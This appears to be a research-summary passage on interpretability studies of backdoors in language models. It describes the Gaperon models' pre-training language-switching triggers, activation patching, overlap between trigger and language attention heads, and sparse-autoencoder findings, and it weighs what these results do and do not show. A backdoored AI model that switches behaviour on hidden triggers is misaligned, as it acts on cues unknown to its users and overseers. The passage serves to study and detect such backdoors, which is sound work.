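The Gaperon models learned backdoors even earlier, during pre-training, because their developers included triggers in the data that make the models switch to another language. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied versions with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They used activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see which parts change the output.

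They looked at attention heads, the units that move information between positions. For each model, they compared the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language in ordinary text. The two groups shared between three and six heads, giving a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both groups) of 0.18 to 0.43. In a model with 500 heads, two random groups of ten would share only 0.2 heads on average.

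Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers use the models' existing language components and do not form new circuits. The overlap is strong evidence that the triggers use existing components. But the overlap alone doesn't establish that no new circuits form, because four to seven of the top trigger heads were not among the top heads for ordinary language. The result also concerns attention heads, so it doesn't show whether the feed-forward neurons that respond to the trigger are redundant.

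*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) found an even less localised backdoor in models that reason with internal vectors instead of written words. No single attention head had an effect above 0.03, and the signal lay in the relations between vectors.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) also studied the Gaperon triggers, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's activity down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. It describes the triggers as redirecting the models' existing ability to generate ordinary text. Overlap is therefore likely near the output, because the model needs the same components to write French whether it is responding to a trigger or to a French prompt.

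But *LLM Forensics* distinguishes between features that recognise the trigger, features that carry its signal forward and features that produce the behaviour. Those that recognise the trigger could be redundant on benign text even if those that produce the behaviour are essential. According to the paper, backdoors involving tool use or harmful instructions may take other routes through a model, and the results for the 24-billion-parameter version are preliminary. A direct test would be to silence the feed-forward neurons of a Gaperon model one at a time and measure the effect on both ordinary text and the response to the trigger.
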